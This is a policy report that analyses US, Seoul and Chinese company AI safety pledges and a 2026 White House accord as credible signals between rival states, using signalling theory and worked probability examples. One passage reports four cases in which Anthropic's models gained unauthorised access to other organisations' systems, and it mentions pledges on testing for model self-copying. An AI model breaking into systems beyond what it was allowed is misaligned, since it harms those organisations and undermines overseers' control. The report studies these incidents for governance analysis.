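# Company AI safety pledges as stand-ins for state commitments in the United States and China

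## What would a rival state need before relying on a company's pledge?

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Each government worries about what the other might do with such models, but neither has signed a treaty that limits what its companies may train or release. The closest they have come is two arrangements from President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026: a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither arrangement prevents anyone from building a model. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council calls it an "AI"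 one. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the governments have not settled which incidents the channel is for or what each side would tell the other.

The existing promises are voluntary and come from companies. There are three main sets. American firms made the White House commitments to the Biden administration from July 2023. Companies signed the Seoul commitments at a summit in May 2024. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies first signed the AIIA commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body guided by the country's industry ministry. If Beijing could take the American promises as evidence that the United States is holding back, and Washington could do the same with the Chinese ones, the promises would serve some of the purposes of a treaty. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness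 of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a situation in which nobody can show that their AI work is unthreatening, and militaries and companies cut more corners on safety for fear that someone else will get ahead.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the policy requires safeguards or a halt. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls promises of this kind if-then commitments. For example, if a model can walk an amateur through making a pathogen, the company withholds it until certain protections work. Companies find out what a model can do partly by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. An open-weight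 model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall it, so a promise to withdraw it if it proves dangerous offers very little protection after release.

### What a free promise can convey

Economists call a pledge cheap talk if the listener cannot verify the information and the speaker loses nothing directly by lying (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding analysis, found that a sensible listener need not ignore cheap talk altogether.

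In their model a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, the receiver acts, and the action affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth falls in. (The theorem has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, had to repair the proof.)

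In a standard special case, a company's real caution is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a foreign government wants to match its response to that number. The company wants the government to respond as if the number were 0.1 higher than it is. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred response. The company can then credibly send at most two distinct messages, one meaning "below 0.3" and the other "above 0.3". A company at exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4. The first message leads to a response of 0.15 and the second to 0.65, which are equally far from 0.4, so the company is indifferent between them, and companies on either side of 0.3 have no reason to lie. A finer scale would not be credible, because companies just under each boundary would claim the higher grade. Once the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no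 message conveys any information.

When a company gives up nothing by making a promise, the promise's value depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explain that full honesty is possible when the sides have common interests, but that the receiver learns nothing when their interests are exactly opposed. The United States and China are somewhere in between. Neither gains from a model that helps terrorists or escapes its developer's control, so a company's statement that it tests for these dangers may deserve a little belief even if the company gave up nothing by making it. But each country would gain if the other slowed down alone, so a promise to slow down should count for almost nothing if the company gives up nothing by making it.

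### Ways of making a promise cost something

The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act that a party without the claimed intention would be unwilling to take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, wrote that leaders can sink costs by bearing them up front, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty that falls only if they fail to follow through, typically because a domestic audience punishes leaders who break their word. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though being able to do so raises the initial risk of war. Fearon left unresolved why the reasoning that rules out bluffs in the model does not seem to work in every real case.

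A company can back a pledge by spending money up front or by risking punishment if it breaks its word. A lab that builds an expensive testing facility has spent the money whether or not it later keeps its pledge. A chief executive who promises to test every model before release spends nothing at the time, and breaking the promise has consequences only if customers, staff, voters or courts punish the company.

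*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies costly signals by whether the cost falls now or later and whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. Fearon's pair covers two of the four combinations, and the paper adds the other two, installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI.

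| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the bill? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a breach costs anything | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
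| Reducible | At once | Yes, good conduct recovers some of it | Investment in more interpretable models |

Company pledges belong mostly in the first row of this scheme. They are meant to tie the company's hands, and their value depends on the size of the penalty for breaking them.

One experiment offers some evidence on how big that penalty has to be. Quek gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one unnamed country threatens another with war over territory, and asked how likely the country was to carry out the threat. The threat came with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For tied hands, sunk costs and installments, only the high cost made the threat more credible than no cost did. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. Because the participants were lay Americans judging an imaginary threat, the results are limited evidence of how a Chinese ministry would read a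 Californian company's safety policy. Still, they count against giving partial credit to a pledge whose breach would only be embarrassing.

CSET's study also looked at companies directly, in a case study on the release of large language models. One example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until another firm had released something comparable, which the study classed as an installment cost. Another was OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a long public account of the model's risks. Researchers liked the card, but it seems to have failed as a signal of caution because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, which made competitors hurry. A foreign government also sees the company actions that were never meant as signals.

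### Why reassurance is the harder case

Much of signalling theory developed from the study of threats. A pledge of restraint is a reassurance, and Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder. By his test, a signal is credible only if sending it would leave a dishonest sender worse off, regardless of how it affects an honest one.

Shifts in power make this test hard to pass. A rising state has good reason to behave well while others can still hold it back, so its good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it will do once they can't. Honest states also hesitate to make reassuring gestures, which often leave them exposed. For example, a country whose leading lab pauses may lose its lead. If few honest states make such gestures, a dishonest state that makes none doesn't stand out. Yoder adds that other states often cannot tell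 which concern motivated an act. A company that delays a model might be cautious, short of chips, or worried about lawsuits.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines similar problems for AI, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. That is a much bigger promise than anything in the company pledges. Patell and Guest argue that if the prize is large enough, an aggressive state will make any up-front sacrifice, wait until it has the advantage, and then break its word. Sunk costs therefore don't distinguish such a state from one that will keep its promise. Intentions can also change, because new people take office or because power alters the people who have it, and then even an honest signal is no longer accurate.

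They are less pessimistic about the realistic case, in which the rival is unsure whether decisive AI capabilities are possible, whether the other side will get them, and whether it would abuse them. Under that much uncertainty, partial reassurance can be enough if it keeps the rival from taking drastic action.

### Five conditions for reliance

This literature suggests five things a foreign government would want before relying on a company's pledge. None of the works above presents them in this form, which this report uses to compare the pledges.

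1. The pledge rules out something its maker would otherwise do. If a company promises to carry on as it was, careful and careless firms can sign with equal ease. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats this as a matter of "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send the signal without performing the act behind it.
2. The pledge covers every actor that matters. Patell and Guest note that a worried state needs to believe two separate things: that the powerful systems it knows about lack the dangerous capability or tendency, and that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. A promise from a list of named companies bears only on the first.
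3. People abroad can see a breach. Verification technology for AI is young, and companies have commercial and security reasons to keep their work secret. Even at home the view is poor. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS (2025) that voluntary information-sharing between AI labs and the US government already faces hurdles and will probably prove insufficient.
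4. Leaving the pledge is costly. Otherwise it binds a company only for as long as the company would have behaved that way anyway. The cost also has to survive a change of chief executive, or of president.
5. The state answers for the pledge. The foreign government's worry is in the end about a country. If the company breaks its promise, or its government orders it to, somebody with authority over the outcome should owe an explanation.

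A pledge can meet these conditions to varying degrees, and one that fails a condition can still be useful. For example, if a company can drop its pledge at any time but must do so publicly, a rival can't count on the pledge lasting but would be warned when it ended. Gaps in coverage or visibility are more serious. If a single uncovered lab or hidden project can produce the capability a rival fears, good conduct everywhere else will do little to reassure that rival.

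### The arithmetic of belief

The following invented numbers illustrate the first two conditions. None is an estimate about any real company or country.

Suppose a rival starts out 30% confident that an actor's restraint is real. The actor then signs a pledge, of a kind that 90% of restrained actors would sign and so would 80% of unrestrained ones. Bayes' rule gives the new confidence as the share of all signers who are restrained:

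(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%

The signature has moved the rival by about three percentage points. Now suppose that the actor does something expensive instead, which 60% of restrained actors would do but only 10% of unrestrained ones:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

The costly act is far better evidence of restraint than the pledge, even though fewer restrained actors perform it than sign the pledge. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which restrained and unrestrained actors take each step, which is 1.125 for the pledge and 6 for the costly act. Three independent pledges would raise the rival's estimate of the chance of restraint from 30% to about 38%, and it would take about fifteen to match one costly act. Real pledges are not independent, since many of the same companies sign them for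 many of the same reasons.

A rival learns more from a refusal to sign than from a signature. With the same numbers, the rival's confidence falls from 30% to about 18% when an actor declines to sign. So a pledge that nearly everyone signs may be most useful to a foreign government for showing who did not. But a company might have mundane reasons for not signing, such as a cautious legal department or the lack of an invitation.

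The more firms a rival state has to rely on, the less likely it is that all of them will comply. Suppose five firms can each build a dangerous AI system, and each is 90% likely to comply, independently of the others. The chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten firms, it falls to about 35%. For a 90% chance that all five comply, each firm would have to be about 98% reliable.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that firms keep or break their pledges independently. If firms watch each other and one breach sets off the next, breaches will cluster. With each firm's reliability still at 90%, clustering raises the chance that all five comply, up to a maximum of 90%. But a race would probably lower each firm's reliability too. The calculation is also relevant only to dangers that a single firm can cause. If the rival is concerned with the average level of care across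 an industry, one defector matters much less.

### A firm's intentions and a state's

So far, "actor" could mean a company or a country. A company's actions are direct evidence about the company but only indirect evidence about its government, and that indirect evidence can be extremely weak.

In the invented example, the costly act raised a rival's confidence in a firm from 30% to 72%. The rival might think the firm and its government are only loosely linked, with the government 45% likely to be restrained if the firm is and 35% likely if it isn't. The 42-point rise in its confidence in the firm would then raise its confidence in the government by only about four points, from 38% to about 42%.

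Analysts disagree about how closely companies are tied to their home states. CSET stresses that companies' motives "may diverge from those of the state in which they are headquartered". Patell and Guest think the gap matters less than it appears to, because a government can buy what its companies make, may draw closer to them over time, and may seem closer to them than it is. They cite research by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power, and private firms' abilities as "an extension of state capabilities".

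A cautious defence planner has good reason to assume that a foreign government can obtain the technology its companies build, but no comparable reason to assume that the government feels bound by their pledges. The planner could therefore reasonably attribute a company's capabilities to the state while treating its pledge as the company's alone. A government can give a rival more reason to rely on the pledge by backing it, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes pairing public and private messages as a potentially powerful signal.

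The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could get a head start. A careless company would be less likely to give up sales by keeping its most capable model off the open market, so the decision seems to be reasonably good evidence that Anthropic is careful. The evidence is not clean, though, because Beijing also learned from the same announcement that an American company had a formidable cyber capability and was sharing it with partners of its choosing.

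Anthropic's conduct in April was close to worthless as evidence about Washington. At the end of June, the US Department of Commerce removed restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two newer Anthropic models that had raised security concerns, and nobody in Beijing could have predicted that decision from what the company did in April. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach to controlling such capabilities volatile.

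## What do the American, Seoul and Chinese pledges say?

Unlike Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview, which concerned one model, a pledge is a standing promise that many companies make in the same words. A foreign government can read it in advance and check whether it would stop those companies from doing anything. The three main pledges are only a few pages each and share a good deal of wording.

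### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

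The full text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Stripped of detail, the companies promise to:

1. red-team their models, with internal and outside testers, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect the weights (the trained parameters) of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff
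4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. develop watermarks or other means of telling users that AI made a sound or an image
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop and deploy frontier systems that help with problems like climate change and cancer

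Under the first and most specific promise, testers are to pay significant attention to whether a model can copy itself, control physical systems, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build. Most of these dangers could affect other countries, so foreign governments have a direct interest in the tests.

But the companies promise only to run the tests and report on them. None of the eight commitments obliges a company to hold back a model that does badly. The preamble comes closest by describing a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them, but it doesn't define "safe", and none of the commitments turns that duty into a rule about release. The eighth commitment is a promise to build more frontier AI. That may be a good thing to promise, but it wouldn't reassure a rival worried about the pace of American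 development.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time. The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of the existing frontier. The testing and reporting duties therefore applied to none of the models people were using when the first seven companies signed.

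Whether the threshold has risen since July 2023 depends on the meaning of "current" in "current industry frontier". If it means the frontier of July 2023, the pledge now covers every generative model that is better overall than the named examples. If the frontier moves with the industry, the pledge covers only models that surpass all existing ones, and a company that is always in second place would never have to red-team its models. The named examples seem to favour the fixed date.

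The red-teaming promise also covers only "major public releases". A company could train a very capable model and use it in-house or supply it privately to a customer without having to test it. The third commitment covers unreleased models, but its purpose is to prevent their theft. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to protect the weights, which the text calls core intellectual property. Even if Beijing fully believed that commitment, it would learn nothing about whether American companies are holding back.

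The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The administration described them as a first step towards binding obligations and said that new laws and enforcement would be needed. The text has no end date in case those laws never arrive, so on a literal reading the promises continue. It also has no procedure for leaving and no penalty for a breach. The public reports are the only regular evidence it provides for. Companies may leave out results on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible, which is sensible but withholds the results a rival would most like to see.

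### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.

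Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the creators of the commitments approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and that the low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows an expanded list from 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified the four new signatories as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. The additions brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese.

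Much of the Seoul pledge comes from the American one. Before the new material, signatories affirm a set of "current best practices", which are the eight White House commitments in the same order and in very similar words. The Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have therefore signed a condensed version of what American companies promised President Biden.

The new material consists of eight paragraphs under three "outcomes": companies manage their risks effectively, they are accountable for doing so, and they are suitably open about it with outsiders. The first outcome contains a procedure that the White House text lacks:

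1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk within those thresholds.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company continues to develop or deploy it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.
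5. In the extreme, if no safeguards can achieve that, the company does not develop or deploy the model at all.

If a new model crosses a company's threshold for help with pathogens, for instance, the company might filter the model's answers, restrict who can use it and protect the weights more heavily. If it then judges the risk low enough, it may release the model. If no measure lowers the risk enough, it has promised to stop. The UK government put this promise near the top of its announcement and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had made it too.

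This is the only duty to stop in the three texts, and it covers development as well as release. Of all their promises, it is the most likely to rule out something a company would otherwise do. How much it rules out depends on the company, which chooses the threshold, runs the assessment and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Two companies could both comply while setting very different limits.

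The text limits that freedom a little. Companies have to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Home governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined, which creates a small link between a company's promise and its state's obligations.

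The commitments apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better model. A model that was in scope last year can fall out of scope without becoming any less dangerous. A company that trails the leader by a few months could argue, on a strict reading, that the commitments don't apply to it.

Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists all three Chinese signatories among those still without a framework when it compiled its tally, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Signatories also promised to be open about how they implement the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should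 still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI's confidential details should therefore go to the US government and Zhipu's to the Chinese government. Neither government is entitled to the details given to the other, so each has only what the other country's companies publish. Like the White House text, the Seoul text has no penalties. It also doesn't set how long the commitments last, and companies may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly.

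### The AIIA commitments

The Chinese text followed in December 2024. The AIIA organised it, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) announced it. CAICT is a research institute under the industry ministry and runs the AIIA's secretariat. The English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) ends with a list of the first 17 signatories, but it translates some of their registered names so literally that they may be hard to recognise. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, the best-known company on the list. "Beijing Volcano Engine" is the cloud business of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and "Beijing Zero One Everything" is 01.AI.

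The other signatories are easier to recognise: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Tencent, Zhipu and the security company 360. They also include two companies from the state telecoms sector, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and China Mobile, which signed in the name of the group company.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both the Chinese (AIIA) and Seoul commitments. No company has signed both the AIIA and White House commitments. Singer found that most developers of powerful generative models had signed either the Seoul or the AIIA commitments by January 2025. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up whose reasoning model he described as a competitor to OpenAI's o1, had signed neither.

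The signatories make six commitments:

1. They appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, set "realistic" risk baselines, take appropriate precautions when they open-source a model, and manage risk throughout development and deployment.
2. They red-team models before releasing or updating them.
3. They protect training data and operational data. This includes detecting data poisoning, in which somebody plants bad data to corrupt a model, and encrypting users' material.
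4. They secure the hardware and software that their systems run on, through regular simulated attacks and a plan for responding to incidents.
5. They disclose their safety measures and their models' capabilities, fields of use and limitations.
6. They research the risks of new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in robots, and share what they find.

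The Chinese pledge is the broadest of the three in one respect. It isn't limited to frontier models, so the promise to test applies to ordinary models and to updates as well as to new releases, and a Chinese company can't escape it by staying slightly behind the leader.

The Chinese pledge is less reassuring about the purpose of the tests. For large models, companies are to focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests mostly measure whether a product works reliably for its customers. The text does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or the use of a model for cyberattacks. Even if the US government accepted that a company had run every test on this list, it might still not know whether the model would help a terrorist.

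The Chinese pledge also gives outside testers no stated role and includes no promise to protect model weights. Omitting that promise makes some sense for companies like DeepSeek that publish their weights. The commitment to take precautions when open-sourcing is more relevant to them. The White House and Seoul texts have no such commitment, but the Chinese pledge describes the precautions only as "appropriate". The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the pledge sets out no procedure for it and has no term, reporting deadline or penalty.

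### Stopping points and realistic baselines

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | December 2024 |
| Convenor | Biden White House | British and South Korean governments | AIIA, with CAICT |
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, 20 by February 2025, of which 3 Chinese | 17 at first, all Chinese |
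| Models in scope | Generative models above the frontier of the time | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | AI models in general, with special attention to large ones |
| Main duties | Red-teaming, protection of weights, public reports | The White House list, plus thresholds and a published safety framework | Safety teams, testing, data and infrastructure security, disclosure |
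| Duty to stop | None | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's own threshold | None |
| Reporting | Public reports on significant new releases | Public framework and updates, with more detail for home governments | Disclosure to stakeholders and the public, with no deadline |
| Duration | Until regulation covers substantially the same issues | No term, and approaches may change with a public explanation | No term |
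| Sanction | None | None | None |

The Seoul and AIIA pledges differ most in what a company must do when a model turns out to be dangerous. A Seoul signatory has to name a level of risk it will not accept and has promised to halt if it can't get the risk below that level. An AIIA signatory has to set a "realistic" baseline and outline how it will identify and reduce risks. Its procedures might include a halt, but it could also continue and still comply with the pledge.

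"Realistic" may be a generous translation. The English version of the 2025 revision keeps the word, but the Chinese wording means something closer to baselines that fit practical needs, and a company's practical needs include releasing products. Seoul signatories also choose their own thresholds, so neither text prevents a company from setting itself an easy standard. But a rival can at least hold a Seoul signatory to the consequence it promised.

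Singer emphasises the resemblance, noting that some of the language is identical, and thinks the Seoul pledge probably inspired the Chinese one directly. He suggests that the missing red lines reflect Beijing's economic priorities, since the government wants to be seen embracing AI after its COVID-era crackdown on technology companies, and firm limits could look too restrictive. That is plausible, though the Chinese pledge contains no explanation for the omission.

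The AIIA text resembles the Seoul commitments mostly in the parts that came from the White House text of 2023: red-teaming, disclosure of capabilities and limitations, and the use of AI for society's great problems. Seoul added a duty to set thresholds and act on them, which the AIIA text doesn't include. American and Chinese companies therefore agree most on the practices that are least burdensome for them.

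The AIIA text goes further on data and infrastructure. The security commitments in the White House and Seoul texts are mainly about protecting weights and finding flaws, whereas Chinese signatories promise encryption, access controls, regular penetration tests and emergency procedures. Doing these properly would take substantial money and staff. The companies' own customers get most of the benefit, but foreign governments also gain something because criminals find it harder to hijack a well-defended system.

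Neither country's list of companies that pledged to stop is complete. Fourteen of the 17 AIIA signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Huawei and Tencent, were not on the Seoul list of February 2025. Six of the 16 White House signatories were also missing: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The Chinese gap is more serious for a rival because it includes several of the country's strongest developers, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the Seoul pledge.

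### The 2025 China framework

CAICT and several partner institutions released a revised Chinese text in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, at a meeting hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese research bodies. The complete text in both languages is CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Set beside the version of December 2024, it looks like this:

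| Part | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | The signatories launch the commitments | CnAISDA members launch them, with CAICT leading |
| I. Teams and baselines | Safety leader and team, "realistic" baselines, open-source precautions | The same duties |
| II. Testing | Red-teaming before release or update | The same duties |
| III. Data | Protection against poisoning, leaks and unauthorised access | The same duties |
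| IV. Infrastructure | Monitoring, simulated attacks, incident response | The same duties |
| V. Transparency | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities and limitations | The same duties |
| VI. Frontier research | Assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Assess misuse in frontier fields and prevent it in high-risk settings |
| VII. Cooperation | No such commitment | Join international dialogues, share good practice, improve AI literacy |

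In many places, the English text now has "security and safety" instead of "safety". The change is probably less significant than it looks, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both ideas and the Chinese title used it before and after. A more interesting difference is that in the Chinese preamble the signatories recognise that self-discipline is key to winning the trust of society, while in the English one they want the trust of the international community. The English version, at least, was evidently meant for readers abroad.

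The change to the sixth commitment is the most important one for a foreign government. In 2024, companies promised to study whether agents and robots might have uncontrollable elements. The revision no longer mentions such elements, or bias and discrimination, and instead addresses people who abuse AI in frontier fields. It is stronger in one way, because companies now promise to prevent misuse in high-risk settings, not just research it. It also brings the Chinese text closer to the American concern with weapons and cyberattacks, although it mentions neither and doesn't define "high-risk".

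The 2024 text contained one phrase relevant to a government that fears an accident in which a Chinese system escapes its developer's control and causes harm abroad. The new version no longer contains that phrase. Its new heading refers generally to preventing risks "in frontier fields", and a company could read loss of control into that, but it would be adding a subject that the drafters had removed.

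The seventh commitment is entirely new. Companies promise to take part in global discussions on AI safety and to share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. That could give foreign experts more contact with Chinese developers, but it gives them no right to inspect a model or see its test results. The second half concerns public education and the "intelligence divide" between those who benefit from AI and those who don't.

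The revision still has no thresholds, duty to stop, term or penalty. CAICT's published text also lacks a list of signatories like the one in 2024, and observers have disagreed about which companies signed. In an accompanying statement, CAICT said it would work with signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosures, testing and verification.

### The 2026 accord

Semafor and Politico reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the newest American text while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026 (cited in Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to gather support. Administration officials also worked on the wording, but the chief architect was Zuckerberg, whose company the text would cover.

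President Trump and six executives signed the result, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Huang. The accord takes up a single page, followed by another of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

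1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
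4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The wording on hacking followed a series of incidents. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The American text of 2026 made runaway behaviour a central concern, whereas the Chinese revision of 2025 removed its reference to uncontrollable agents. However, the phrase "in unintended ways" limits the American promise to models that break into computers against their developers' wishes. It doesn't cover models that do so on instruction, so it gives no assurance to a Chinese official worried about deliberate American hacking.

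The accord is stronger than the 2023 White House commitments in two ways. It applies during training, whereas the White House commitments tied red-teaming to public releases, and it calls for an outside check on the company's controls as well as its models. But each company can choose its own checker. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

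It is weaker than the Seoul commitments on when to stop. The four layers set no threshold and include no promise to withhold a model. Companies have to fix the problems they find, but they could keep training or selling the model while they do. The auditor's reports go to the board, and no layer requires the company to publish them.

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025, so the accord added oversight but no new developers. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House lunch, but neither signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists AMD's Lisa Su and Palantir's Alex Karp among the guests who didn't. AMD may have stayed out because it is known for its chips, but so is Nvidia, which signed. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is harder for a rival to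 overlook, because both have published frontier safety frameworks and signed pledges in 2023 and again at Seoul. Those pledges formally still stand, but neither company has accepted the accord's outside auditor or board committee.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and Stan found no penalties or timetable in it. It has no expiry date. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time, and say they are committed to them either way. The Biden White House had presented its own text as a step towards binding rules, so the 2026 wording gives a foreign government less reason to expect legislation.

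Administration officials announced a timetable later, when they met company representatives on 3 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

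## Have the companies done what they pledged?

The first deadlines under the 2026 accord fall on 31 December 2026, so it has no compliance record yet. The older pledges do, but none of them made anyone responsible for checking compliance. Most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who read what the companies chose to publish.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on the eight commitments, which it divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The full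 team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a promise to advance privacy that did not say what would count as an advance.

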